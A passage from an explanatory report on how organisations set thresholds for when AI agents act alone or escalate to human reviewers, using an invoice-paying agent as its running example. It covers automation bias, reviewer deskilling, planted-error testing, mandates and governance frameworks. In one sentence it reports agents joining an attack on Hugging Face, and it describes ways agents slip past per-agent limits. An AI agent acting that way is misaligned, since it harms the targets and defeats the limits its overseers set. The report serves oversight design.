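Results also vary between hospitals. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports a meta-analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 44.7 percent of patients with AI and 36.7 percent without. At her own hospital, doctors in a three-month trial found adenomas in 40.1 percent of patients with AI and 41.8 percent without, and the unit stopped using the software.

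These medical trials compare a doctor who has AI with a doctor who doesn't. Vaccaro and colleagues used a harder test, in which the human and AI together also had to beat the AI alone. A firm setting a threshold needs this comparison because it must decide whether to involve the clerk or let the agent act. Even those experiments don't quite match the clerk's job, since their participants mostly saw advice on ordinary cases, while she sees the invoices that the agent could not settle.

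### Automation bias and routine approval

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly. Unlike correlation neglect, where a clerk looks at the letterhead but counts it twice, automation bias leads the clerk to approve the invoice because the agent recommended it. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study in which 42 percent of non-expert physicians accepted incorrect AI diagnoses. Explaining the AI's decisions does not reliably solve the problem. Amin and colleagues cite research in which explanations did not appear to reduce overreliance, and some in which they may have increased it.

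People may also stop reading requests because they have too many to approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission by default for every file it writes and every command it runs, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The programmer Simon Willison argues that such "confirmation fatigue" is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behavior. In the newer auto mode, a second AI program checks each action for signs of danger, so the developer can leave the agent to work.

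*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, reports that people approve 93 percent of agents' requests. It is hard to judge oversight from this rate without knowing how many requests should have been refused. If 93 percent of them were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 93 percent.

The same problem affects q. Suppose 98 of every 100 escalated invoices are sound and two are forged. A clerk who approves them all without opening one is right 98 percent of the time, so her q is 0.98, the same as the careful clerk's in the earlier example. A clerk who reads them, catches nine forgeries in ten and never refuses a sound invoice has a q of 0.998. Reading the invoices adds only 1.8 percentage points to q, but it prevents 90 percent of the fraud. A firm that looks only at its reviewers' overall accuracy could easily miss that one of them has stopped reading.

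### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A clerk who used to check 200 invoices a day and now sees 20 gets less practice. Whether this makes her worse is harder to establish than it seems, and much of the debate is about one study. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change, so that the doctors had time to get used to the AI.

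Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without AI, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterward. The difference of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

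The drop is worrying, but it did not extend to advanced adenomas, the most serious findings the study counted. Their average number per examination was 0.062 before and 0.063 after. Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so something else may have changed between the autumn and the winter. Zhou notes that the paper does not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. She adds that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which of the later patients were examined without AI. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study and calls it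 an early signal.

Pedersen and colleagues did not find the same effect. Their 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The experienced doctors' detection rate was 28.3 percent in the first phase and 27.2 percent in the last. Three of the six got worse and three got better. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but that gain almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors. Those with the lowest rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase. The result is less certain for the inexperienced group because some did fewer than 30 examinations in that phase.

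Both studies may be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unassisted work by doctors who still used AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after doctors had stopped using AI. The latter suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors' situation is closer to the clerk's, since she judges some invoices herself while the agent handles the rest. But the doctors in both countries still carried out every examination. The clerk no longer sees most invoices, and neither study can show what happens to a person who gives up that much of her work.

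People who learn with AI may fare differently from people who already have the skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI scored better on measures of quality in their later examinations. The study included only six doctors, so the evidence is weak, but it makes it less plausible that using AI always erodes skill.

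### The enrichment paradox

Park and colleagues tried to turn scattered findings about lost skill into a general theory. They describe human capability H, between 0 and 1, and the share D of tasks that people delegate to an AI of capability K. In slightly simplified form, their two equations are:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn by practicing the tasks they keep, at a rate set by α, and forget through delegation, at a rate set by β. The small number ε lets someone with almost no skill start learning again, very slowly. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are (γ) and when others delegate (δ). Delegation can therefore reinforce itself, because a person who delegates loses skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so she delegates more.

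In simulations with 100 artificial people, average capability stayed above 0.80 as long as K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85 and 0.162 at K = 0.90. Park and colleagues therefore place a critical value near 0.85, though it ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92 as they varied the assumptions. They call the pattern the enrichment paradox, after a similar result in ecology, because a better AI leaves its users less capable. The equations alone keep a stable state of full human skill for any K below 1, so the drop near 0.85 comes from random variation in the simulation, which pushes people out of that state at lower values of K.

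Park and colleagues simulate mandatory practice as a remedy. When K is 0.90, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI raises their average capability from 0.159 to 0.305. This is the paper's headline 92 percent improvement, but 0.305 is still less than a third of full skill and well below 0.5, which they treat as the cutoff for resilience. In their simulation, people must do 40 percent of tasks without AI to pass that cutoff.

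Park and colleagues' main test against real data used mathematics scores from PISA, the international comparison of 15-year-olds. Their model fits 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 closely (R² = 0.946) with only three adjustable numbers. This close fit does not show that the scores support the claims about AI. The test uses the share of people using the internet in each country as a proxy for delegation, and the data end in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of the year. Schools also changed in other ways over this period, and the pandemic closed many of them. Park and colleagues accept that they cannot establish causation.

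A more basic problem is that school scores cannot confirm or refute a critical value of K. The test uses internet use as the figure for delegation, so it needs only the first equation, which does not contain K. The scores also declined gently, and Park and colleagues place calculator-type tools in the safe region of their model, so the data come from a region where they expect no collapse. They call the critical value a hypothesis, and a firm should not treat 0.85 as a safety limit for its agent.

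The model's estimates of forgetting also rest on little evidence. The rate for medicine comes from a single comparison, in which Budzyń and colleagues measured a drop over 12 weeks. An experiment with school students is better evidence about AI itself. Park and colleagues report that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17 percent lower than a control group on exams without it. A version that gave hints but no answers eliminated the decline. This supports the modest claim that people keep a skill by using it. The US aviation regulator already recommends that pilots fly manually during quiet phases of a flight. The firm could likewise have the clerk process some ordinary invoices without the agent, although nobody has shown what share would be enough to maintain the skill.

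### More auto-approval and more interruptions

People's supervision of an agent, like their skill, may change with use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, who can turn on full auto-approval to let the agent work without requesting permission for each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for new users.

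Anthropic favors the explanation that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. They could instead have become complacent and stopped checking because the agent usually gets things right, but the increase in interruptions counts against this. The Decoder describes the increase less favorably, writing in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

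However, interruptions are an ambiguous measure. A user who has to approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but after turning on auto-approval, she can stop it only by interrupting. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore have replaced refusals, and the total amount of intervention may have fallen. Interruptions also don't always catch mistakes. Anthropic attributes 32 percent of the interruptions in its sample to missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

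The experienced users are also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its findings in mid-February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Users who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it well before then. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. It adds that the default settings make newcomers approve everything, so some of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing a setting they never liked.

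When businesses built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. If agents fail more on complex tasks, oversight is lightest where p is lowest. Anthropic says the likely reasons are that approving every step becomes impractical in long tasks and that experienced users may take on more of the complex ones, but neither reason would mean that the lighter supervision was safe.

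The figures suggest that users have not given up supervision entirely, but they do not show that users catch errors. To show that, Anthropic would have to know when the agent went wrong and whether people stopped it then. Inside the company, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This suggests that the extra trust was at least partly deserved, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

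Programmers can also watch rather than approve because they can test code before releasing it and undo most changes. Only 0.8 percent of the actions in Anthropic's wider sample appeared irreversible. The invoice agent, however, sends money, which a fraudster can transfer elsewhere within hours. If the clerk notices the problem after the payment, she may be unable to recover the money even if she knows exactly what went wrong.

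### What a reviewer needs and how to test it

Oversight is real only if the reviewer can tell that something is wrong and can still change the outcome. To check the new bank account on the 3,000-euro invoice, the clerk needs a source that the fraudster doesn't control, such as a phone number from the firm's own records. She also needs to know what a suspicious change looks like and have enough time to make the call. The payment has to wait for her answer, and a refusal has to stop it. If she has only the agent's summary and ten seconds to decide, she takes part in the process but doesn't oversee it. Anthropic similarly argues that oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and warns against rules that require a person to approve every action.

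A firm can check most of these conditions by looking at how it has arranged the work, but not whether the clerk is paying attention. Real frauds are too rare to test this, so the firm can plant errors. Someone other than the clerk prepares false invoices with known faults and mixes them into her queue, and a separate control blocks payment if she approves one. The firm then counts how many faults she catches and how many sound invoices she refuses. It keeps the two figures separate because overall accuracy hides the difference between a careful clerk and one who approves everything.

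To test whether the clerk can resist the agent's mistakes, the planted errors have to include ones that the agent misses, such as forged invoices that it recommends paying. Invoices it has already marked as suspicious test only whether she can follow a warning. If the firm presents similar forgeries with and without the recommendation, the difference in her catch rate shows how much the agent's opinion sways her. To check for lost skill, the firm can repeat the version without a recommendation every few months, much as Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted examinations over time, but with faults of known difficulty.

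A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors a reviewer catches. If the clerk catches 45 of 50 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent. For the firm to be 95 percent confident that she catches at least 98 percent, she would have to catch about 150 planted errors without a miss. If the firm spreads that test over a year, her skill or the agent may change before it ends. Pooling the results of several reviewers would bring the total up faster, but a weak reviewer would be hidden in the average.

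The test can also change what it measures. A clerk who finds a forgery every morning will read more suspiciously than one who has not seen any for months, so a high catch rate during a burst of testing may overstate her ordinary attention. Planting forgeries rarely and irregularly reduces this problem but takes longer to produce a usable number. The extra suspicion may be worth having, though. If the firm tells her afterward which invoices were false and what the agent had recommended, she learns when its advice is unreliable, which the idealized person in the model of Amin and colleagues never learns.

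## How an organization sets thresholds across many people and agents

A clerk's score on planted errors is valid only for the pace at which she was tested. If she had several minutes per invoice, the firm can't apply the score to a day when three times as many arrive.

With one agent and one clerk, the finance manager can foresee such a day. But suppose the firm grows into a group with 200 agents that match, pay, query and file invoices for a dozen subsidiaries. Each day they take 50,000 actions without asking and escalate another 400 cases. Each agent can escalate to either of two reviewers, the clerk or a new colleague, which makes 400 agent-reviewer pairs. Each pair can have a sensible threshold and the group can still lose too much money, because errors add up and spread, and all the escalations draw on the same two people's time.

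### How small risks add up

Even an error rate as low as 1 in 10,000 means five errors a day at 50,000 actions a day. If the errors are independent, fewer than one day in a hundred will pass without any. At an average loss of 300 euros per error, the group loses 1,500 euros a day, or 3 cents per action.

The cap on a single case barely limits this total. The firm earlier set that cap, R, at an expected loss of 1,500 euros. If all 50,000 actions reached it, the expected loss would be 75 million euros a day. The group therefore needs a budget for the expected loss from all actions in a day or a month, which the finance manager divides among the kinds of action. It still needs R, because one payment can carry most of the risk even when the total is within budget.

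An average of five errors a day can also mean about five every day, or none for 99 days and 500 on the hundredth, when a developer's update makes all the agents misread the same date format. Agents that share a model are likely to share its mistakes, so the group also needs a limit on how much money it can send out in a day before a person checks.

Limits on individual agents don't restrict what many agents can do together. If each agent may pay up to 5,000 euros, ten of them can each send 4,900 euros to the same fraudulent account without exceeding their authority. The organization has to limit the total that all its agents can pay to one account. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and limits on individual agents did not restrict what they did together.

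One agent's mistake can also become another agent's input. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a supply-chain example in which one agent makes up an inventory figure and the agents that use it order far too much stock or too little.

A long chain of steps can fail often even when each step is reliable. If an invoice goes through 20 steps that each succeed 99 percent of the time, and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, so nearly one invoice in five goes wrong. If the same difficult invoices tend to fail at several steps, fewer invoices fail overall, and the success rate could be as high as 99 percent. It can't be lower than 80 percent, because 20 steps that each spoil 1 percent of invoices can spoil at most 20 percent in total. For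 the chain to succeed 99 percent of the time with independent failures, each step would have to succeed about 99.95 percent of the time.

It is usually easier to add a check than to perfect every step. Suppose a check finds and repairs nine in ten of the failures so far. A check after step 20 raises the success rate from 82 to 98 percent, but one after step 10 raises it only to 90 percent, because the remaining steps add new failures. If the agent sends a payment at step 12, though, a check at step 20 comes too late to stop a wrong one. The group should therefore put a check just before the first step that nobody can undo, even if a later check would find more errors.

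### How many cases two reviewers can take

Two reviewers who each work eight hours a day have 960 minutes between them. With 400 escalations a day, they have 2.4 minutes per case. With 1,200, they have 48 seconds, which may not be enough for one phone call to a supplier. Both figures assume that the reviewers take no breaks and have no other duties.

A stricter threshold can let more errors through. Suppose the finance manager is unhappy about the five errors a day and tightens the threshold, so that the agents escalate another 800 cases, including four of the five errors. The catch rates in the table are invented, but a firm could measure its own by planting errors at both workloads.

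| | 400 escalations | 1,200 escalations |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 2.4 minutes | 48 seconds |
| Faulty cases among the escalations | 40 | 44 |
| Share of these that reviewers catch | 90% | 70% |
| Faulty cases that reviewers miss | 4 | About 13 |
| Errors in actions the agents take alone | 5 | 1 |
| Total that get through | 9 | About 14 |

The tighter threshold would help only if the reviewers could still catch at least 82 percent of the faulty cases in 48 seconds each. Otherwise the group would do better to leave the threshold alone, hire another reviewer or find a faster way to check the 800 cases.

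The cost of asking also changes when reviewers are busy all day. For a single pairing, c was the price of the clerk's time, 20 euros in the earlier example. Now each question also displaces another, and the group bears the loss that the other review would have prevented. It can account for this by ranking cases by the expected loss that each minute of review prevents. This is (q − p)L divided by the minutes the review takes, where p is the chance that the agent is right alone, q is the chance of a right outcome if it asks, and L is the loss from an error.

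| Case | p | q | L | Loss prevented | Minutes | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged invoice for €200 | 0.80 | 0.98 | €200 | €36 | 1 | €36 |
| Unusual charge on a €3,000 invoice | 0.95 | 0.99 | €3,000 | €120 | 6 | €20 |
| Ordinary invoice for €20,000 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | €20,000 | €10 | 2 | €5 |

The group would start at the top of the list and work down until the 960 minutes ran out. In this example, the largest invoice ranks last, although many managers would probably send it to a reviewer first. The ranking does not override the cap, so a case with an expected loss above R has to wait for a reviewer however low it ranks. The ranking depends on good estimates of p, so the fixed check on changed bank accounts should stay separate from it.

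The group also shouldn't plan to use all 960 minutes. In a standard queueing model with two reviewers and random arrivals and handling times, the average wait is a third of the average handling time when the reviewers are busy half the day, and more than four times the handling time when they are busy 90 percent of the day. If 400 cases averaging 2.4 minutes each fill all 960 minutes, the queue in the model grows without limit.

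### Whom to ask

The reviewers may differ in skill and in how busy they are, so the group must also decide who should receive a case. Robotics researchers studied a version of this problem because CoBot relied on whoever was around.

Several people in CoBot's building were willing to help it, but only when their work schedules allowed, and an available person was not always nearby. The robot's planner could use information about availability to choose a route where it was more likely to find help. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2021; first presented in 2012) considered what the robot should do if nobody is at the lift when it arrives. It can wait, or it can fetch someone from an office, which may be quicker but interrupts that person's work. Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed potential helpers about distance, interruptions and how often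 they would help, then used the answers in an algorithm that aims to limit both office interruptions and task time.

Some people are more helpful than others, and anyone may be too busy to help. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, built a model that separates the two. They had 140 people do timed maintenance jobs in a virtual office, where a mail robot sometimes asked to be led to a room. People led it to the right room in 29.3 percent of 1,260 requests, declined 21.3 percent and ignored 45.3 percent. The remaining responses were mistakes of some kind. The researchers used these data to estimate the chance that a person helps:

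P(help) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), where f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ.

Here b measures how busy the person is, from 0 for no time limit to 1 for no time to spare. The share of the robot's last five meetings with her in which it asked for help is ρ. Her helpfulness is h, which is 0 for a typical person and which the robot can only infer from her past responses. Since ρ is always multiplied by b, frequent requests make her less willing to help only if she is busy.

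According to this formula, a typical person with free time helps about 49 percent of the time. If she has barely enough time to help and finish her own job (b = 1/7), and the robot asks for help at two in five of their meetings, the figure falls to 20 percent. Under the same conditions, it is 74 percent for someone one standard deviation more helpful than average and 2 percent for someone one standard deviation less helpful, so an office-wide average would predict neither person's behavior well.

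Nanavati and colleagues then tested the model with another 100 people, each of whom met two versions of the robot 20 times. With the full model, the robot asked 7.8 times on average and received help 3.8 times. A version that ignored individual differences asked 9.6 times and received help 3.3 times. A version that ignored how busy people were, which resembled the earlier Carnegie Mellon approach, asked 10.4 times and received help 3.5 times. The full model led to clearly fewer requests and refusals than either alternative, but the difference in help received was statistically significant only against the version that ignored how busy people were.

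The experiment took place online with one potential helper at a time, so it did not test how a robot should spread requests among several people. A robot that learns who is helpful may keep asking the same few people. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could burden women in particular, because earlier research found that women tend to be more altruistic than men, or that people expect them to be. They suggest penalizing the robot for repeatedly asking the same person.

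The group could use similar routing, but it would need a different measure of helpfulness. The robot can detect when a busy person ignores it, but a busy reviewer may click "approve" without reading, and the software will record that as an answer. If the group sent more cases to whoever answered fastest, they might go to a reviewer who had stopped checking. It would do better to route cases by each reviewer's catch rate on planted errors and the time she has left that day, with a limit on her share of the queue. Without that limit, the better reviewer would get most of the difficult cases, and her colleague would get too little practice to improve.

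### From a list of actions to a mandate

To set its thresholds, the group first divides the work into actions, because a single threshold for "invoice processing" would apply equally to reading an invoice and sending money. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) divides each action further into a trigger, a decision and an execution, with optional controls on the decision and the execution. For a payment, the trigger is the arrival of the invoice, the decision is whether to pay it, and the execution is the bank transfer. The group can let the agent make the decision and still have a person or a program control the transfer.

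The finance manager then rates each action for how much an error would cost and whether anyone could undo it. IMDA likewise lists the reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine its risk, along with the range of actions open to it and its level of autonomy. The ratings might look like this:

| Action | Loss from an error | Can anyone undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | A few minutes of work | Yes | The agent acts alone |
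| Schedule a payment for tomorrow | None if someone cancels it in time | Yes, until the bank sends it | The agent acts alone |
| Send a payment to the account on file | Up to the invoice amount | Perhaps, if the supplier cooperates | The agent acts alone up to €5,000 if it meets the threshold |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Every payment until someone notices | Often not | A reviewer always decides |

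Changing a bank account can cost more than any single payment, even though the change moves no money and may look like office administration. The table also shows that the group can make some actions easier to reverse. If it holds payments overnight, it has several hours to cancel any that are wrong, but suppliers get their money later.

These ratings become rules in the mandate. For the paying agents, the mandate might allow payments of up to 5,000 euros per invoice to listed suppliers, and only to the account on file. It might also set a daily limit of 20,000 euros per supplier across all agents. The agents would have to escalate everything else, and the mandate would expire at the end of the year unless the finance manager renewed it.

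The mandate also has to cover agents that give each other work. Ferreira distinguishes the principal, on whose behalf an agent acts, from the delegator, who assigns it a task. If a querying agent settles a dispute with a supplier and tells a paying agent to send the money, the querying agent is the delegator, but the group is still the principal. The paying agent should check the instruction against the group's mandate, because otherwise an agent that isn't authorized to pay could get around that limit by asking one that is.

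Ferreira also considers options other than acting or asking. An agent may monitor a situation, defer a decision or deliberately do nothing. For example, if the delivery record for an invoice will arrive tomorrow and payment is not due for two weeks, the agent can wait without taking any of the reviewers' time.

A mandate written only in an agent's instructions works only if the agent follows them, so the group enforces it through permissions in other software. IMDA recommends limiting the tools and outside systems an agent can use, and distinguishes permission to read data from permission to change it. A matching agent, for example, needs to read payment records but not change them. The payment software can also reject any payment over 5,000 euros from an agent, regardless of what the agent concluded about the invoice.

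Such limits are harder to enforce on an agent that operates an ordinary computer and browser, because it can do anything a person could, including make payments, without a dedicated payment tool. The group has to set the limits on the accounts the agent can log in to. Each agent should also have its own login, so that the group can trace a payment to one agent and block that agent without stopping the other 199.

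The group next decides where escalations go and what happens if nobody answers. An unanswered payment request should wait. If the software approved requests after an hour of silence, payments would go through unchecked whenever reviewers had too many requests to answer in time.

Finally, the group names the person who may change the threshold, in this case the finance manager, who owns the process. Who deserves blame if he sets it badly is a separate question. Reviewers should be able to suspend an agent immediately but not give it more autonomy, since a tired reviewer has a reason to want fewer escalations. The group should also require the finance manager's approval for every update from the developer, since an update can in effect change the threshold.

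### How much evidence more autonomy needs

Suppose the agents have processed one kind of invoice many times without an error, and a reviewer has checked each one. Before the finance manager lets them act alone, he needs to know what that record proves.

If the true error rate is e and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when e is about 3/n. So after n error-free trials, the finance manager can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n. To claim at most 1 error in 10,000 with the same confidence, the manager needs about 30,000 error-free trials.

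He can also use this to work out how much the agents can put at risk. With a budget of 3 cents of expected loss per action, 300 clean trials justify autonomy only where an error would cost 3 euros or less. The limit rises to 30 euros with 3,000 trials and to 300 euros with 30,000.

At the group's volume, agents can produce 30,000 trials in less than a day, but people have to check the results. At 2.4 minutes per trial, checking them would take the two reviewers 75 full working days. If the reviewers detect only 80 percent of errors, the group needs about 37,500 trials to support the same claim.

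Good agents will often fail such a strict test. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. After a single error, the finance manager would need about 47,000 trials in total to make the same claim. He should decide in advance how many trials to run and how many errors to allow. If he keeps testing until the figures look good, he can no longer claim 95 percent confidence.

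The trials must also resemble the work that follows. Thirty thousand small invoices from one supplier are weak evidence about large invoices from a hundred suppliers, and a record from before a model update may not apply after it. Fraud is even harder to predict from past trials, because criminals who learn which invoices the agents pay without review can make their forgeries look like those. Even a perfect record would therefore not put an upper bound on the future error rate.

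Rare actions take too long to collect in sufficient numbers. If the group receives ten changes of bank account a day, it would need 12 years of working days to collect 30,000. Testers can add planted cases, but these only show how the agents handle forgeries the testers thought of. It makes more sense to keep a reviewer involved in these actions, or to reduce the loss from an error by holding the first payment to a new account.

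IMDA recommends that organizations introduce agents gradually and keep monitoring them. The group could begin by recording what the agents would have done while people still make the decisions. It could then let the agents pay small invoices with an overnight hold, and continue to check a random sample of payments after removing the hold. Without this sample, the group would learn only about errors that somebody complains about.

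### When to take autonomy back

The finance manager shouldn't demand 95 percent confidence before reducing the agents' autonomy. A false alarm takes some reviewing time and delays some payments, while a missed problem may do far more harm.

He can still choose a trigger that doesn't go off constantly. If errors are independent and average five a day, chance alone will produce 10 or more on about one day in 30, and 12 or more on about one day in 180. If the true rate then doubles to 10 a day, a trigger set at 10 errors will go off on 54 percent of days, and one set at 12 on 30 percent. The higher setting would therefore take about three days to detect the change instead of two, but it would raise far fewer false alarms.

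This works only for errors that the group finds quickly, and a supplier may take weeks to complain about a missing payment. The group also needs triggers that don't depend on complaints. It might suspend autonomy if a developer changes the model, if the reviewers start to miss more planted errors, or if the share of invoices that the agents pay alone rises sharply without explanation. One very large loss should also trigger a suspension, whatever the average.

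The group also has to decide what happens to the work. If it sent all 50,000 actions to the two reviewers, they would need 125 days to review one day's actions at 2.4 minutes each. To finish within the day, they could spend only about a second on each action. A better plan would stop only the risky kinds of action, keep the harmless ones running and hold payments that are not yet due. For the rest, the group needs people who still know how to do the work. Marx and colleagues suggest that systems should occasionally hand tasks back to people, even tasks they could fully automate, partly to preserve this ability.

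The group can stop an agent altogether by revoking its mandate or shutting it down. If the group revokes the mandate but leaves the agent's bank login active, the agent may still be able to make payments it no longer has the right to make. If the group shuts the agent down halfway through a batch, it may not know which payments went out. The group should therefore block the agent's access to the bank first, then let the agent finish its records or have someone reconstruct them.

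### The published schemes and the evidence for them

Several schemes from 2025 and 2026 could help an organization make these choices, though none is a complete method. They differ mainly in their reasons for involving a person.

For Marx and colleagues, who gets control depends mainly on what knowledge is missing and on the nature of the problem. They distinguish knowledge of what happened, what is true now, what will probably happen, what the rules allow and how to do a task. An "orchestrator", which may be a person or an AI, compares this knowledge with four features of the problem: whether it is routine, how serious the consequences are, how clear the goal is and how many solutions are possible. It then gives control to the user, the system or both.

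Two cases from manufacturing illustrate the framework. A company that inspects car parts for paint defects has thousands of past examples, a clear goal and only two possible decisions, and mistakes are forgivable, so the AI can run the inspection. If a new type of part arrives, the AI still decides and sorts, but a person controls the result. Choosing the site of a new factory is rare and hard to reverse, so the AI may screen locations while people keep a share of the decision. These results are sensible, but most managers would probably reach them without the framework. It gives no figures for how serious the consequences must be or for weighing them against good knowledge. If the orchestrator is an AI, someone has to set a threshold for its decisions too.

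Ferreira's scheme starts from authority and involves a person when an action falls outside the mandate or the agent judges that it should ask. In *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, Engin (2025) places each arrangement on three continuous scales: who has decision authority, how independently the process runs and how accountability is arranged. In that framework, a threshold is a point on a scale where the kind of governance has to change. The group might reach one when it stops reviewing every payment and starts checking samples, since it then needs an audit team more than a second reviewer. Engin argues that fixed categories become outdated because developers constantly update systems, and that they can't account for the different risks one system poses in different settings.

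IMDA's approach is the most practical of the four. IMDA asks for human approval at significant points, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for regular audits of whether that oversight still works. It accepts that continuous oversight of everything an agent does is impractical at scale. Its four levels of human involvement draw on the five user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, leaving out the consultant, whom an agent asks for expertise and preferences.

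Most of these schemes would have a person check a payment to a new bank account, but they would differ if the agent gained access to a reliable service that confirms who owns an account. The service would supply the knowledge the agent lacked, removing much of the reason Marx and colleagues would give for involving the clerk. The payment would be just as hard to reverse, so IMDA's reason would remain. Under Ferreira's scheme, nothing would change until the group amended the mandate. An organization could settle the question using the calculation with p, q, c and L, since the new service raises p but leaves L unchanged.

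| Scheme | Main reason to involve a person | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | Missing knowledge, unfamiliar problems, serious consequences | Two illustrative cases, no test |
| Ferreira | Limits of the mandate, and the agent's judgment of the situation | Theory only |
| Engin | The balance of authority, autonomy and accountability | Case studies that illustrate the framework, no long-term validation |
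| IMDA | High-stakes or irreversible actions | Industry feedback and company case studies, no controlled comparison |

Engin acknowledges that the three scales also lack validated measures, so two managers could place the same agent at different points. Singapore's guidance draws on more practical experience. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that it is voluntary. The government published an updated version in May 2026. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that this version incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and adds case studies involving PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the case studies as examples of how organizations put the guidance into practice, including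 for systems with several agents and for automation bias.

Case studies like these can show that companies are able to follow the guidance, but not that following it helps them lose less money or catch more errors, particularly since a company is unlikely to volunteer its failures. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that Singapore's government is still reviewing its frameworks as agents become more autonomous. In October 2026 the government also introduced a guide to testing agents, which Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes as a four-step process that includes identifying risks and designing tests. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) also reports an accreditation scheme for testing firms.

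The model of Nanavati and colleagues has better experimental support than any of these schemes, but it covers only whether a robot should ask a particular person for help at a particular moment. For a comparable test of a whole scheme, researchers would need to track losses, reviewers' time and catch rates on planted errors for several months in similar workflows, some with the scheme and some without. The group could run a small version of this test itself by introducing its new thresholds in six randomly chosen subsidiaries first and in the other six later.

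## What responsibility means and whether AI leaves a gap in it

Even a well-tested threshold lets some errors through. When an error hurts somebody, people ask who is responsible, but "responsible" has several meanings. They may want to know who caused the harm, whose job it was to prevent it, who has to explain it, who deserves blame or who has to pay. The answers can differ even for a single forged invoice.

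### The forged invoice

An electronic invoice can contain the same information twice, once on a page for people to read and once as data for software. Suppose a forger intercepts a 3,000-euro invoice from one of the firm's oldest suppliers and replaces the account number in the data with his own, but leaves the page unchanged. The developer's check for changed bank accounts reads only the page, so it finds nothing unusual.

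The agent estimates its chance of being right at 0.99. With a careful clerk (q = 0.98) and a cost of 20 euros per question, the cost rule gives a threshold of about 0.973 for this invoice, so the agent pays without asking. It takes the account number from the data, and the forger withdraws the money the same afternoon. If the agent had asked, the clerk would have compared the payment order with the page and seen that the account numbers differed. The supplier, which has already delivered its goods, waits another six weeks for its money.

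Everyone followed the procedure. The finance manager set the threshold by the cost rule, and the agent's past estimates had matched its results. The executive read the developer's test results before approving the deployment. The developer had tested the agent on every kind of forgery it knew about, but had never come across this kind. The clerk had no reason to look at the invoice.

### Five senses of responsibility

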